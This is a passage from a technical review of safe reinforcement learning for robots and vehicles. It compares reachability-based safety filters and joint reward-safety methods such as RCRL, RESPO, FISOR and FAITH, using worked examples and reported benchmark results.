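RAPCPO also did better than RC-PPO in the deterministic tasks, where RC-PPO's assumptions hold. After the same amount of training, RAPCPO succeeded in 78% of runs with the point robot and 89% with the aircraft, compared with 62% and 74% for RC-PPO. Faster learning probably explains much of this gap.

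With p = 0, the hopping robot hardly moved, which kept its cost very low. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply and the success rate improved little.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish crashes from runs that are too slow. With p = 0.5, a policy that crashes half the time meets the requirement. Omidi and colleagues' method avoids this by setting a separate limit on the probability of failure.

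### How far this is from maximising return

RC-PPO and RAPCPO suit tasks such as docking or delivery, where the system must reach a target and the designer wants to save fuel or time on the way. Many tasks have no such end point. A walking robot may have to go as fast as possible, and a warehouse robot may earn a reward for every parcel it delivers. If the warehouse robot's target is its charging dock, the policy that uses the least energy or time is to drive straight there without delivering anything.

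A return can also rank outcomes when the ideal one is impossible. In the earlier example where the point with brakes got more reward for moving closer to p = 2 or p = −2, the best safe policy was to stop at a wall. If those two positions are the target instead, no safe run can reach it, so RC-PPO cannot find a sufficient budget. The designer could move the target to the wall, but would first have to work out where the best safe policy ends up.

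EFPPO comes closer to handling an arbitrary return. Its objective is the sum of costs over an endless run. So and Fan discount the costs slightly to keep that sum finite, which makes it an ordinary discounted return apart from the sign. In all their experiments, though, the cost measures progress towards a target region.

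## Adding reward through a safety filter

RC-PPO and EFPPO put the goal or the cost into the same recursion as the margin, whereas a safety filter keeps them separate. The task policy maximises an ordinary return and may be trained without any safety information. A critic and a fallback policy, trained without reward, check each action the task policy proposes. This works with any reward, including the warehouse robot's point per parcel.

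### How a filter decides

The simplest filter, used in Recovery RL, switches between policies at a threshold. At every time step, the task policy proposes an action and the safety critic scores it. If the score is below the threshold, the fallback policy chooses the action for that step instead.

Suppose the point with brakes is at p = 0.5 with v = 0.98, each step lasts 0.02 units of time, and the task policy outputs full acceleration. The safety value is 0.02 now and would be −0.02 after the step, so a filter with a threshold of 0 replaces the acceleration with full braking.

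Full braking changes the action much more than safety requires here, since any acceleration up to about 0.01 would keep the point in the safe set for another step. A second kind of filter selects the acceptable action nearest to the proposed one, usually by minimising the squared distance between them. In this case it would output about 0.01 instead of −1.

Finding the nearest action can be slow when the critic is a neural network and the robot has dozens of joints. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, make the search easier by training a second network to predict how fast the safety value changes with each action. For systems where the action enters the dynamics linearly, the search becomes a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Their filter lets the safety value V fall no faster than αV, where the user picks α. For the point moving right, V falls at a rate of v(1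 + a) under acceleration a, so the rule is a ≤ αV/v − 1. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, where V = 0.18, the point may accelerate at up to 0.125 with α = 5, but must brake at 0.775 or harder with α = 1. Full braking always satisfies the rule inside the safe set.

With one linear condition and no limits on the action, a formula gives the action nearest to the proposed one that meets the condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) shifts the proposed action in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest, just far enough to meet the condition. The method trains several critics and weakens the correction when they disagree. This avoids large corrections based on poor predictions but also relaxes the filter in unfamiliar situations.

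The third kind of filter tests a proposed action by simulation, as in the rollout check described earlier. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out that the simulation usually tests whether switching to the fallback policy would be safe, when it should test whether continuing with the task policy would be. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates one step of the task policy followed by the fallback policy, and rejects the step if the fallback fails. Suppose the task policy is steering a car around an obstacle, and the fallback can only brake in a straight line. Braking after one step of steering would hit the obstacle, so the filter rejects the step, even though continuing to steer would have been safe.

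Another method, gatekeeper, also tries later switching times. For example, it might simulate the task policy for two seconds before switching to the fallback, when the car has passed the obstacle and can brake safely. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. The benefit depends on how far ahead gatekeeper simulates, and shrinks as the fallback improves. With the safest possible fallback and a long enough simulation, the one-step test would reject only actions that leave the safe set.

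### Jerky overrides and poor substitutes

A filter that switches at the last moment can make a machine jerk, which engineers call chattering. The fallback pulls the system back from the edge of the safe set, the filter lets the task policy's next action through, and the system returns to the edge. Kim and Kim tested their filter on a double pendulum balanced on a cart and a one-legged hopping robot, comparing it with a version that switched whenever the safety value fell below 0.2. Their smoother filter led to higher rewards and fewer failures during training. The four-legged robot described earlier also stayed safe far more often with smaller, earlier corrections than with last-moment switching.

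A small correction can still be bad for the task. Suppose a robot's goal is behind a pillar and its task policy always proposes driving straight ahead. The nearest safe action is to drive straight ahead more slowly, and eventually to stop in front of the pillar. Going around would need a sharp turn, which is further from the proposed action. *FAITH* makes the general objection that minimising the change at each step ignores long-term return.

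A filter that looks only one time step ahead can also react too late. Ju and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that scuffs a foot and falls several time steps later. Their critic therefore predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a fixed number of time steps. In simulations of a four-legged robot on unfamiliar terrain, 25 time steps (half a second) worked best. With 50, the critic was harder to train and often too pessimistic, so the filter intervened more and returns dropped.

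A third difficulty affects learning. In the example at p = 0.5 and v = 0.98, a nearest-action filter replaces every proposed action between 0.01 and 1 with 0.01. These proposals all earn the same return, so the task policy gets no information about which way to change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares its effects in two kinds of training.

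In the first kind, the filter is part of the environment, and the task policy's critic has to learn the filter's effects from experience. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the training algorithm calculates how the corrected action depends on the proposed one. Where aliasing occurs, this dependence is exactly zero in some directions, so the learning signal in those directions disappears. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing harmed the second approach more, but with suitable remedies the second approach matched or outperformed the improved version of the first in a range of tasks.

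A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. This need not lower the best achievable return, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself.

### Why a perfect filter need not lower the best safe return

These objections suggest that filtering must cost some performance. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that in the long run it need not, provided that the filter is perfect. A perfect filter φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and has two properties at every state in the safe set:

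- The action it returns, φ(s, a), always keeps the system in the safe set.
- If the proposed action was already safe in this sense, the filter returns it unchanged.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the task policy can propose anything, but the environment carries out φ(s, a) and pays the reward for that action. The best achievable return from s then satisfies

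V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). The best return of any policy that never fails satisfies the ordinary equation with the choice restricted to safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

The filter returns only safe actions, by the first property, and it returns any safe action the policy proposes, by the second. The two maxima are therefore taken over the same set of actions, so the two equations are the same. When γ is below 1, the update is a contraction and the equation has only one solution, so the two best returns are equal.

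If training gets within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy's return. The system never fails during training, however bad the early task policies are, as long as each run starts in the safe set. Because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process, an algorithm proved to converge on such processes also converges here if its usual conditions (such as enough exploration) still hold. Hsu and colleagues had stated the same separation of safety from performance in 2023 for control problems in general, and the new theorem adds the results about learning.

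The point with brakes is an extreme example. The earlier task rewards it for getting closer to p = 2 or p = −2. If the task policy always accelerates to the right, a perfect filter lets the point accelerate from rest in the middle to p = 0.5, where its speed is 1 and braking is the only safe action left. The filter then brakes until the point stops at the wall. This is the fastest safe route, so no safe policy can do better on the task.

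The theorem compares this result with the best *safe* policy. In the same task, crashing into the wall earned a higher return than any safe policy. If the point could pass through the wall, it could stop at p = 2 and collect a reward of 0 per step forever. A perfect filter prevents both, and the theorem doesn't limit how much return is lost as a result.

The result holds for any perfect filter, whether it replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe one or with full braking, because a well-trained task policy can propose the best safe action itself. For example, the robot facing the pillar can learn to propose the turn. The earlier objections about jerky overrides and poor substitutes still apply to a task policy that never trained with the filter or hasn't trained for long enough. The theorem doesn't cover how long the training takes.

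### What a perfect filter has to know

Identifying safe actions correctly requires the exact largest safe set. Learned critics have the error rates described earlier, and designers usually raise the threshold to compensate. With a threshold of 0.2, the point stops at p = 0.8 instead of at the wall and earns −1.2 per step instead of −1. This lowers its return after stopping from −100 to −120, and no further training of the task policy can recover the difference. If the critic instead classifies unsafe states as safe, the filter lets the system enter doomed states, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

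Smooth filters are also imperfect because they can intervene before they need to. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, every acceleration keeps the point in the safe set for the next step, but Kim and Kim's rule with α = 1 requires braking. Raising α makes the filter more permissive and its interventions more abrupt.

Randomness is a more basic problem because the theorem requires the system to avoid failure with probability one. A safe action must therefore keep the system in the safe set whatever happens next. If gusts follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, a gust could always push the point over the wall. The largest safe set is then empty, and the theorem doesn't apply.

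One solution is to assume a limit on the gusts, as reachability analysis does. The guarantee then covers only conditions within that limit, which engineers call the operational design domain. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues think this suits a robot vacuum cleaner, but are more wary of it for self-driving cars, where a low average failure rate can hide a rare situation in which the car always fails.

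### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They used a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

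The researchers trained the safety critic and fallback policy with reinforcement learning on the margin alone, so the filter only approximated a perfect one. They used two versions of the filter. One relied on the critic's score, with a threshold chosen by trying several values (0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle). The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation.

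With the simulation check, the task policies had no violations during training, in either task or with any seed. With the critic alone they had some, but fewer than with either comparison method: CPO, and SAC with runs that ended at the first violation. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. CPO learned much more slowly. With more training, it caught up on the Goal task but stayed below the simulation-checked filter on the Circle task.

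On the Circle task, that filter also led to faster learning and a higher return than SAC, which the theorem doesn't predict. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall leads to many crashes early in training, and that the filter lets the policy spend this time on useful driving instead.

The zero counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They leave out any collisions during the 2 million steps used to train the safety policy beforehand. The check also needs an accurate simulator. The tests support the claim that filtering need not hurt the final policy, but they don't show how to train a real robot from scratch without accidents.

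### FAITH: training the task policy through a learned filter

*FAITH*, from October 2026, replaces the search for the nearest safe action with a neural network. The network takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction. With safe scores positive, its training minimises

‖a′ − a‖² + λ max{0, δ − Q(s, a′)}

where a is the proposed action, a′ is the corrected one, Q is the safety critic and δ is a small safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises actions that the critic scores below δ, and λ rises during training until it dominates.

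If no action scores δ or more, an exact search for the nearest acceptable action has no solution, but this formula still gives an action. With a large λ, it favours the action with the highest safety score, which limits the harm when failure is unavoidable. The task policy trains on reward alone, using runs in which the filter corrects its actions.

The researchers tested this on the point with brakes from the example above, with the same reward, and on a version of the Circle task. They also varied how they trained the task policy, with three training runs for each version.

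| How the task policy trained | Point: return | Point: safe runs | Circle: return | Circle: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the filter | −220.6 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| Through a finished filter that no longer changed | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.46 | 100% |
| Without the filter, which was added afterwards | −230.5 | 97.5% | 8.96 | 98.4% |

An exact controller for the point achieved a return of −219.4, so the learned filter reduced the return very little. In the Circle task, a policy that had not adapted to the filter lost more than half its return. The finished filter worked almost as well with a new task policy as with the one it was trained with, which supports the argument that one safe set can serve many tasks.

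The result for the point is a little surprising, since a perfect filter would turn even constant acceleration into the best safe route. The point's loss probably comes from flaws in the learned filter. The researchers suggest that an unadapted task policy also fills the training data with unsafe actions, which makes a good filter harder to learn.

In the largest test, a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, had to keep its whole body out of a region that represented a person. Falling over did not count as a failure. The two comparison methods used the same kind of walking policy, one with no filter and one with a hand-designed filter that corrected only the robot's walking speed and direction. That filter has a setting for how fast the robot may approach the region.

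| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Hand-designed filter, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Hand-designed filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In ordinary walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and failed in only two of 4,096 runs. The hand-designed filter did nearly as well at a setting of 1, with practically the same return and 12 failed runs.

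When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, FAITH earned about 30% less return than the safest hand-designed filter. It stayed safe in 38 more of the 4,096 runs, a difference small enough to be chance. Its return was lower because the robot had learned to fall away from the protected region when it couldn't both keep its balance and stay clear. This is the right behaviour for the problem as posed, since only entering the region counted as unsafe, but a real robot's owner might also care about damage from a fall. The researchers showed the same behaviour on a physical G1 but did not measure its safety rate. They claim no formal guarantee for the trained controller because of the discount and the learning errors.

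### Games against an opponent

In a competitive game, whether an action is safe can depend on what the opponent does next. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and a player who causes a safety violation loses immediately. Wu, Yang and colleagues give each player a perfect filter, built to keep that player safe whatever the opponent does. They consider a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

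They prove that the same pair, run through the filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players may use only safe actions. The reasoning is close to the single-player case. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, that player could also have gained by proposing it in the filtered game, where the filter would have left it unchanged, so the original pair would not have been an equilibrium. The result covers only opponents who also stick to safe actions.

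Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated adversary, then trains task policies against each other with the filter in place. In the main test, two simulated four-legged robots faced each other on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tried to reach the other's end first. A robot lost if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In a second game, one robot attacked and the other defended. The researchers trained the comparison methods without a filter, then tested each with and without S2C's filter. The arrows in the table show the change from adding it.

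| Method | Even game: wins | Even game: safe runs | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Run ends at first violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
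| CPO | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but didn't make them good players. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the strongest comparison method's win rate by 22 percentage points without making it safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep outputting unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them constantly. This agrees with the Circle result from FAITH, though the tasks are very different.

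S2C was also the hardest method to exploit. In the even game, its toughest opponent in the test won 11 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. Some of these opponents had no filter, so S2C did reasonably well even against players that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. It still violated safety in about one game in ten, which a perfect filter would have prevented.

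The researchers also had a real robot play the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten rounds in each role. As attacker, S2C achieved its aim in seven rounds and stayed safe in eight, while the best comparison method achieved its aim in five and stayed safe in six. As defender, S2C achieved its aim in seven rounds and stayed safe in nine, compared with six and eight for the best comparison method. With so few rounds, these differences are only suggestive.

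### Allowing a small risk

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a filter for cases where zero risk is impossible. The designer sets a limit on the total probability of failure and divides it among the time steps. The filter accepts a proposed action if taking it, then following the fallback policy from the next step on, keeps the probability of ever failing below that step's share. Unlike Recovery RL's score, this probability doesn't depend on how risky the task policy is.

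When the filter rejects an action, the program teaches the task policy that the action was worth zero. Rewards are never negative in this method, so a rejected action can't look better than an accepted one, and the policy learns to stop proposing it. (The trick would backfire with the point's rewards, which are all negative, unless the designer first added a constant to them.)

For problems with a manageable number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within the limit and that learning converges to the best policy that meets the limit on each step. That policy can be much worse than the best one for the total limit. In the earlier example from Omidi and colleagues, each gamble had an 8% chance of reaching the target and a 2% chance of failure, and the limit on failure was 16%. Split evenly over 100 steps, that limit is 0.16% per step, so the filter would reject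 every gamble. Splitting the whole limit over the first seven steps instead would allow seven gambles, which reach the target 42% of the time, compared with 64% for the best policy. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an even split is usually too cautious, and suggest carrying the unused risk forward after each step.

RECREG also handles rules that depend on the past. In the video game Seaquest, one rule was that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single image of the game doesn't show whether the submarine is about to break this rule, so the method adds a record of progress towards a violation to the state. The failure set can then be defined as a set of states, as before. On small test problems, RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in the larger ones. In Seaquest, a neural-network version earned more reward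 than the other methods tested and kept violations low, but the guarantees hold for this version only if its learned model of the game is accurate enough.

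## Optimising safety and reward in one policy

A filtered system has two policies, one for the task and one for emergencies. A single policy could do both jobs if it learned to pursue reward wherever failure is avoidable and limit the damage everywhere else. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a policy because one trained only for safety takes the safest action in every state, although this is necessary only at the edge of the safe set.

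### Two objectives, split by state

For a policy π, let R(s) be the return from state s and V(s) the lowest margin along the trajectory that π produces. The problem has two parts:

- From savable starting states, maximise R(s), subject to V(s) ≥ 0.
- From all other starting states, maximise V(s) and ignore the return.

For the point with brakes at p = 0.5 and v = 1.2, full braking overshoots the wall by 0.22, while half-strength braking overshoots it by 0.94. Both runs fail, but full braking is better under the second part of the problem.

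V here measures the safety of the current policy, not of the safest one. If training covers every starting state from which some policy could keep the system safe, and the current policy meets the constraint from all of them, it can keep the system safe from every state in the largest safe set.

The difficulty is that the program doesn't know at the outset which states are savable.

### A penalty weight for every state

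Many CMDP methods adjust a single penalty weight, called a multiplier, during training. In the two-part problem, every savable state has its own constraint, so Yu and colleagues' method, RCRL, trains a network that outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state. The policy tries to maximise the average of

R(s) + λ(s)V(s)

while the multiplier network tries to minimise it, with λ(s) never below 0. If the policy is safe from s, V(s) is positive, so the network lowers λ(s) towards 0 and only the return matters. If the policy fails from s, V(s) is negative and λ(s) rises. In a savable state, the rise stops once the policy has learned to stay safe. In a doomed state it never stops, so the program caps λ(s) at a large value.

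When λ is at its cap of 1,000, overshooting by 0.94 instead of 0.22 adds 720 to the penalty. In the task that rewards the point for approaching p = 2 or p = −2, returns differ by at most 200 with γ = 0.99, so the return hardly matters and the policy brakes fully. The same formula therefore produces both parts of the problem without a list of savable states. Yu and colleagues prove that the formula's solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity, provided that each problem has only one solution.

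They also prove that training converges to a local optimum if the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. A very different policy might still be better, and the proof covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions.

On a point mass like the one with brakes, the learned safe set closely matched the one computed by a numerical solver. In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that lay partly outside the permitted range of heights. RCRL followed the circle accurately where it could and had no violations by the end of training. A version that used a hand-designed control barrier function was also safe, but it treated almost any vertical speed as dangerous and flew horizontally. Two methods that penalised the total cost earned more return by leaving the permitted range.

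RCRL is not safe during training and may not be safe afterwards. It has more violations early on because it explores the edge of the safe set instead of staying well inside it.

### Why the multiplier can swing

Near the edge of the safe set, increasing reward and increasing safety often require opposite changes to the policy. If the point is approaching the right-hand wall, accelerating improves the return, but braking improves the safety value. The policy's update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, which are the directions of steepest improvement, so the multiplier determines whether the update favours accelerating or braking.

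A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Suppose the policy chooses only the position x where the point stops, the return is x, and the wall is at 1. The policy then maximises x + λ(1 − x), so each unit increase in x adds 1 through the return and subtracts λ through the safety term. The solution is x = 1 and λ = 1, where these two effects cancel.

Suppose training starts with x = 0.5 and λ = 1. This point is safe, so λ falls. The return now outweighs safety, and x rises. When x reaches the wall, λ is well below 1, so x keeps rising. λ starts to rise only after x passes the wall, and x doesn't turn back until λ exceeds 1. The two values circle the solution without getting closer, and x is beyond the wall about half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, their distance from the solution grows by about 64% every 100 updates.

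The swings are usually smaller in real problems, because the return levels off near its best value. But real critics also make mistakes, which this example leaves out. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that the return critic, the cost critic and the policy all learn from one another, so a small error in one can spread to the others and make training very unstable.

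One remedy is to change how the multiplier is adjusted. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. In the example above, reacting to the current violation is enough to turn the circle into an inward spiral. The paper derives its cost from a safety value, learned from recordings of extreme driving, that covers both collisions and loss of control. In simulation and on a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the method reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods it was compared with.

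Another remedy, which RAPCPO uses, is to remove the conflicting part of each update.

### RESPO: weighting by the chance of failure

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that RCRL handles only deterministic systems and policies. They also object to using the worst margin as a training signal in tasks where the run continues after a violation. Suppose a robot drives through one deep hazard zone and ten shallow ones. If it learns to avoid the shallow ones, its worst margin stays the same, so the safety signal doesn't reflect the improvement. The worst margin also gives the robot no reason to return to the safe set after a violation it couldn't prevent.

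Their method, RESPO, replaces the worst margin with C(s), the discounted sum of future costs, which counts every violation. It also estimates p(s), the probability that even a very safe policy will fail from s. The policy then maximises the average of

(1 − p(s))(R(s) − λC(s)) − p(s)C(s)

With λ = 10, a state where failure is certainly avoidable (p = 0) gives the return a weight of 1 and the cost a weight of 10. At p = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 8.2. At p = 1, the return has no weight, and the policy is trained only to reduce the cost. Updates to the multiplier λ are also multiplied by 1 − p(s), so states where failure is certainly unavoidable no longer increase it.

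Ganai and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy under their objective gets back into the safe set whenever some policy can, and does so with the lowest possible discounted cost. When outcomes are random, the weights only express a preference. They don't limit the probability of failure, whereas Omidi and colleagues' method does.

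RESPO needs four learning rates, because p has to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. If p learns too fast, it measures the risk of the current policy, which may be much worse than the safest one. If p learns too slowly, the multiplier can become very large in the meantime, making it hard for the policy to improve its return. In experiments, both mistakes led to cautious policies with low returns.

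With the right speeds, RESPO generally had the highest return among the safety methods in simulated navigation, flying and running tasks, with few or no violations. Any safety method with a higher return had several times as many violations. For example, in a task where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL had a slightly higher return than RESPO but over three times the violations. An ordinary CMDP method with a budget of zero had few violations but got almost no reward.

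### FISOR: separate steps on recorded data

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, avoids the multiplier altogether. It learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs that includes both safe and unsafe behaviour, and it splits the training into three steps:

1. A safety critic learns the discounted safety Bellman equation. The program can't try out new actions, so the critic estimates the safest action among those in the data. It does this by giving recorded actions that are safer than its current estimate nine times the weight of those that are less safe.
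2. A return critic learns in a similar way which recorded actions lead to high returns.
3. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to the good ones. In a state that the safety critic calls savable, unsafe actions get a weight of zero, and the weight of a safe action grows exponentially with its return. In a doomed state, the weight depends only on safety.

The critics never learn from the policy, so a mistake in the policy can't spread back to them.

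For deciding which states are savable, Zheng and colleagues prefer the worst margin to the sum of costs that RESPO uses. Costs are never negative, so a state is savable only if its predicted total is exactly zero, which a neural network rarely outputs. A safe state's margin can be well above zero, so the network can be slightly wrong and still classify the state correctly. When they used the sum of costs, the program marked far too many states as doomed. In one task, where a car had to drive fast inside a boundary, the normalised return fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

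Of the seven methods tested on 26 tasks, FISOR was the only one to stay within the cost limit on all of them, and on 20 it had the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit. The limit still allowed a cost of 10 per episode on the harder navigation and running tasks and 5 on the others, and FISOR's average cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks. On a task where a car pushes a box, its average cost was 89% of the limit, or about nine per episode.

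Safety also reduced the return. On nine simulated driving tasks, FISOR's average normalised return was 0.36, while another method achieved 0.63 but incurred ten times the permitted safety cost.

Learning what to do in doomed states turned out to matter a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues gave no weight to recorded actions in those states, the cost rose on all six navigation tasks they tried. On one, it went from a third of the limit to more than five times the limit. A learned policy will sometimes enter states that the critic classifies as doomed, so it has to learn how to get out of them.

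### Safe Score Matching: following one gradient at a time

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, September 2026) adapted this approach to learning by trial and error. Like FISOR, it uses a diffusion model as the policy, because most policies output a bell curve over actions, which has only one peak. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right has two good groups of actions with a bad group between them, and a bell curve may put its peak in the middle, straight at the obstacle. A diffusion model starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, so it can represent both routes.

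During training, the program teaches the diffusion model which way to shift an action:

- In a savable state, if the action is safe, shift it towards higher return.
- In a doomed state, shift it towards a higher safety value.

RCRL adds these two gradients together. Safe Score Matching always follows just one of them, so they can't cancel and there is no multiplier to tune. The safety critic chooses which one to follow, so its errors matter more. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic is never wrong by more than ε, raising the threshold from 0 to ε stops it from treating any unsafe state or action as safe. They kept the threshold at 0 in their experiments and say it is hard to know when such an error bound holds.

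They compared five methods on two running and swimming tasks with a speed limit. RAC is the version of RCRL that learns from stored experience. CAL and ALGD are CMDP methods that use a multiplier, and ALGD also uses a diffusion policy. The cost is the average number of steps above the speed limit, and the CMDP methods had a cost budget of 25.

| Method | Swimmer: return | Swimmer: cost | Half-cheetah: return | Half-cheetah: cost |
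|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

RAC's half-cheetah result averages two very different outcomes. In two of the five training runs, the policy broke the speed limit at almost every step. Yu and colleagues reported a policy with no violations in their quadrotor test, so RCRL's behaviour seems to depend heavily on the task and the training run. One explanation may be that the multiplier never settled. RESPO's results are also less impressive than they look, because it was trained for ten times as many steps as the others.

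Safe Score Matching also did well on a simulated quadrotor and an F-16, where it had the best or nearly the best task performance and its predictions that a state was safe were the most reliable. The exception was the quadrotor with a circular path and height limits, where it followed the path most accurately but predicted the fewest states to be safe, and RESPO's predictions were more reliable.

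### Capping the task value

In October 2026, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combined reward and safety in the value function itself. An earlier example showed why simply adding reward to the safety equation fails: a few steps of reward can make a doomed state look safe. The new equation prevents this by computing the safety value separately, without any reward, and using it as a cap. Leaving out disturbances and random outcomes, it is

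Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, Kg(s)} + γ min{r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), Y(s, a)}

Here r is the non-negative reward for taking action a, and Y(s, a) is the safety value of taking a and then following the current policy. K is a large number that multiplies every margin, including those used to compute Y.

Suppose K = 1,010 and an action leads to a crash with a safety value of −0.2 before scaling. The cap Y is then −202, and the joint value Q can't exceed about −200, however much reward the action brings. For a safe action with a high enough cap, neither minimum has any effect, and the equation reduces to r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the ordinary equation for return. The policy picks the action with the highest Q, so it has only one gradient.

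The cap depends on the policy, the policy depends on Q, and Q depends on the cap. With either Y or Q held fixed, updating the other is a contraction. Updating both together may not be, because a tiny change in Q can change which action is best, which makes Y jump. The safety critic therefore learns faster than Q, so that it roughly matches the current policy before Q changes much.

### How large K has to be

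If K is too small, the cap also cuts into the value of safe actions. The most that r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) can be is R + R/(1 − γ), where R is the highest reward. In the safe set the cap is at least Kδ, where δ is the smallest safety value that any of the admissible safe policies has from any safe state. The cap therefore never interferes if

K ≥ (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ)

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives 1,010. With δ = 0.01 it is 10,100, and with δ = 0 no finite K is large enough.

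For the point with brakes, δ is 0, because states on the edge of the safe set have a safety value of 0, and any continuous system has such states. A positive δ is possible only because the theory deals with a finite number of states.

The running example shows what a finite K costs. Add 2 to the point's reward, so that resting at a position x between 0 and 1 earns x per step. The best safe policy rests at the wall and earns a return of 100. Under the joint equation, resting at x keeps its full value only while 101x ≤ K(1 − x). With K = 1,010, the best resting place is therefore about 0.91 and the return is about 91. With K = 10,100 the point stops at 0.99, and with K = 101 it stops at 0.5. A fixed penalty that is too small makes a policy reckless, but here a K that is too small makes it timid. (The safety proof has its own, usually lower, minimum for K.)

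The researchers ran nearly the same example on a grid of 60,379 states, with walls at −1 and 1 and a target at 1.2. They calculated how much return each method lost on average compared with the best safe policy. No method had any violations.

| Method | Average return lost |
|---|---|
| Joint equation, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Task critic restricted to safe actions | 0.30 |
| Filter that picks the nearest safe action | 0.30 |
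| Filter that switches to the safest action | 0.45 |
| Joint equation, K = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint equation, K = 5,000 | 1.11 |
| Joint equation, K = 1,000 | 5.61 |

The joint equation was perfect with the largest K but worse than all three alternatives with smaller values. The second row shows a flaw in the alternatives, which all had the exact safe set but used a task critic that had learned without any safety restriction. Such a critic may value a safe action for the reward from unsafe actions that could follow it, and so rank the safe actions wrongly. FISOR's return critic also learns without the restriction and may have the same problem.

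### What the proofs cover

For problems with a finite number of states, actions and disturbances, the researchers prove that learning converges to a policy that never leaves the safe set and earns the highest return any safe policy can, whatever disturbances occur. The proof requires K to meet the bound and the safety critic to learn much faster than the joint critic, along with two other conditions that are harder to check.

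The first is that learning must end up close to a set of value functions whose policies are already safe. The proof shows that once learning is close enough, it gets closer and stays there, but not that training will reach this set from an arbitrary start. The theorem also does not guarantee safety during training.

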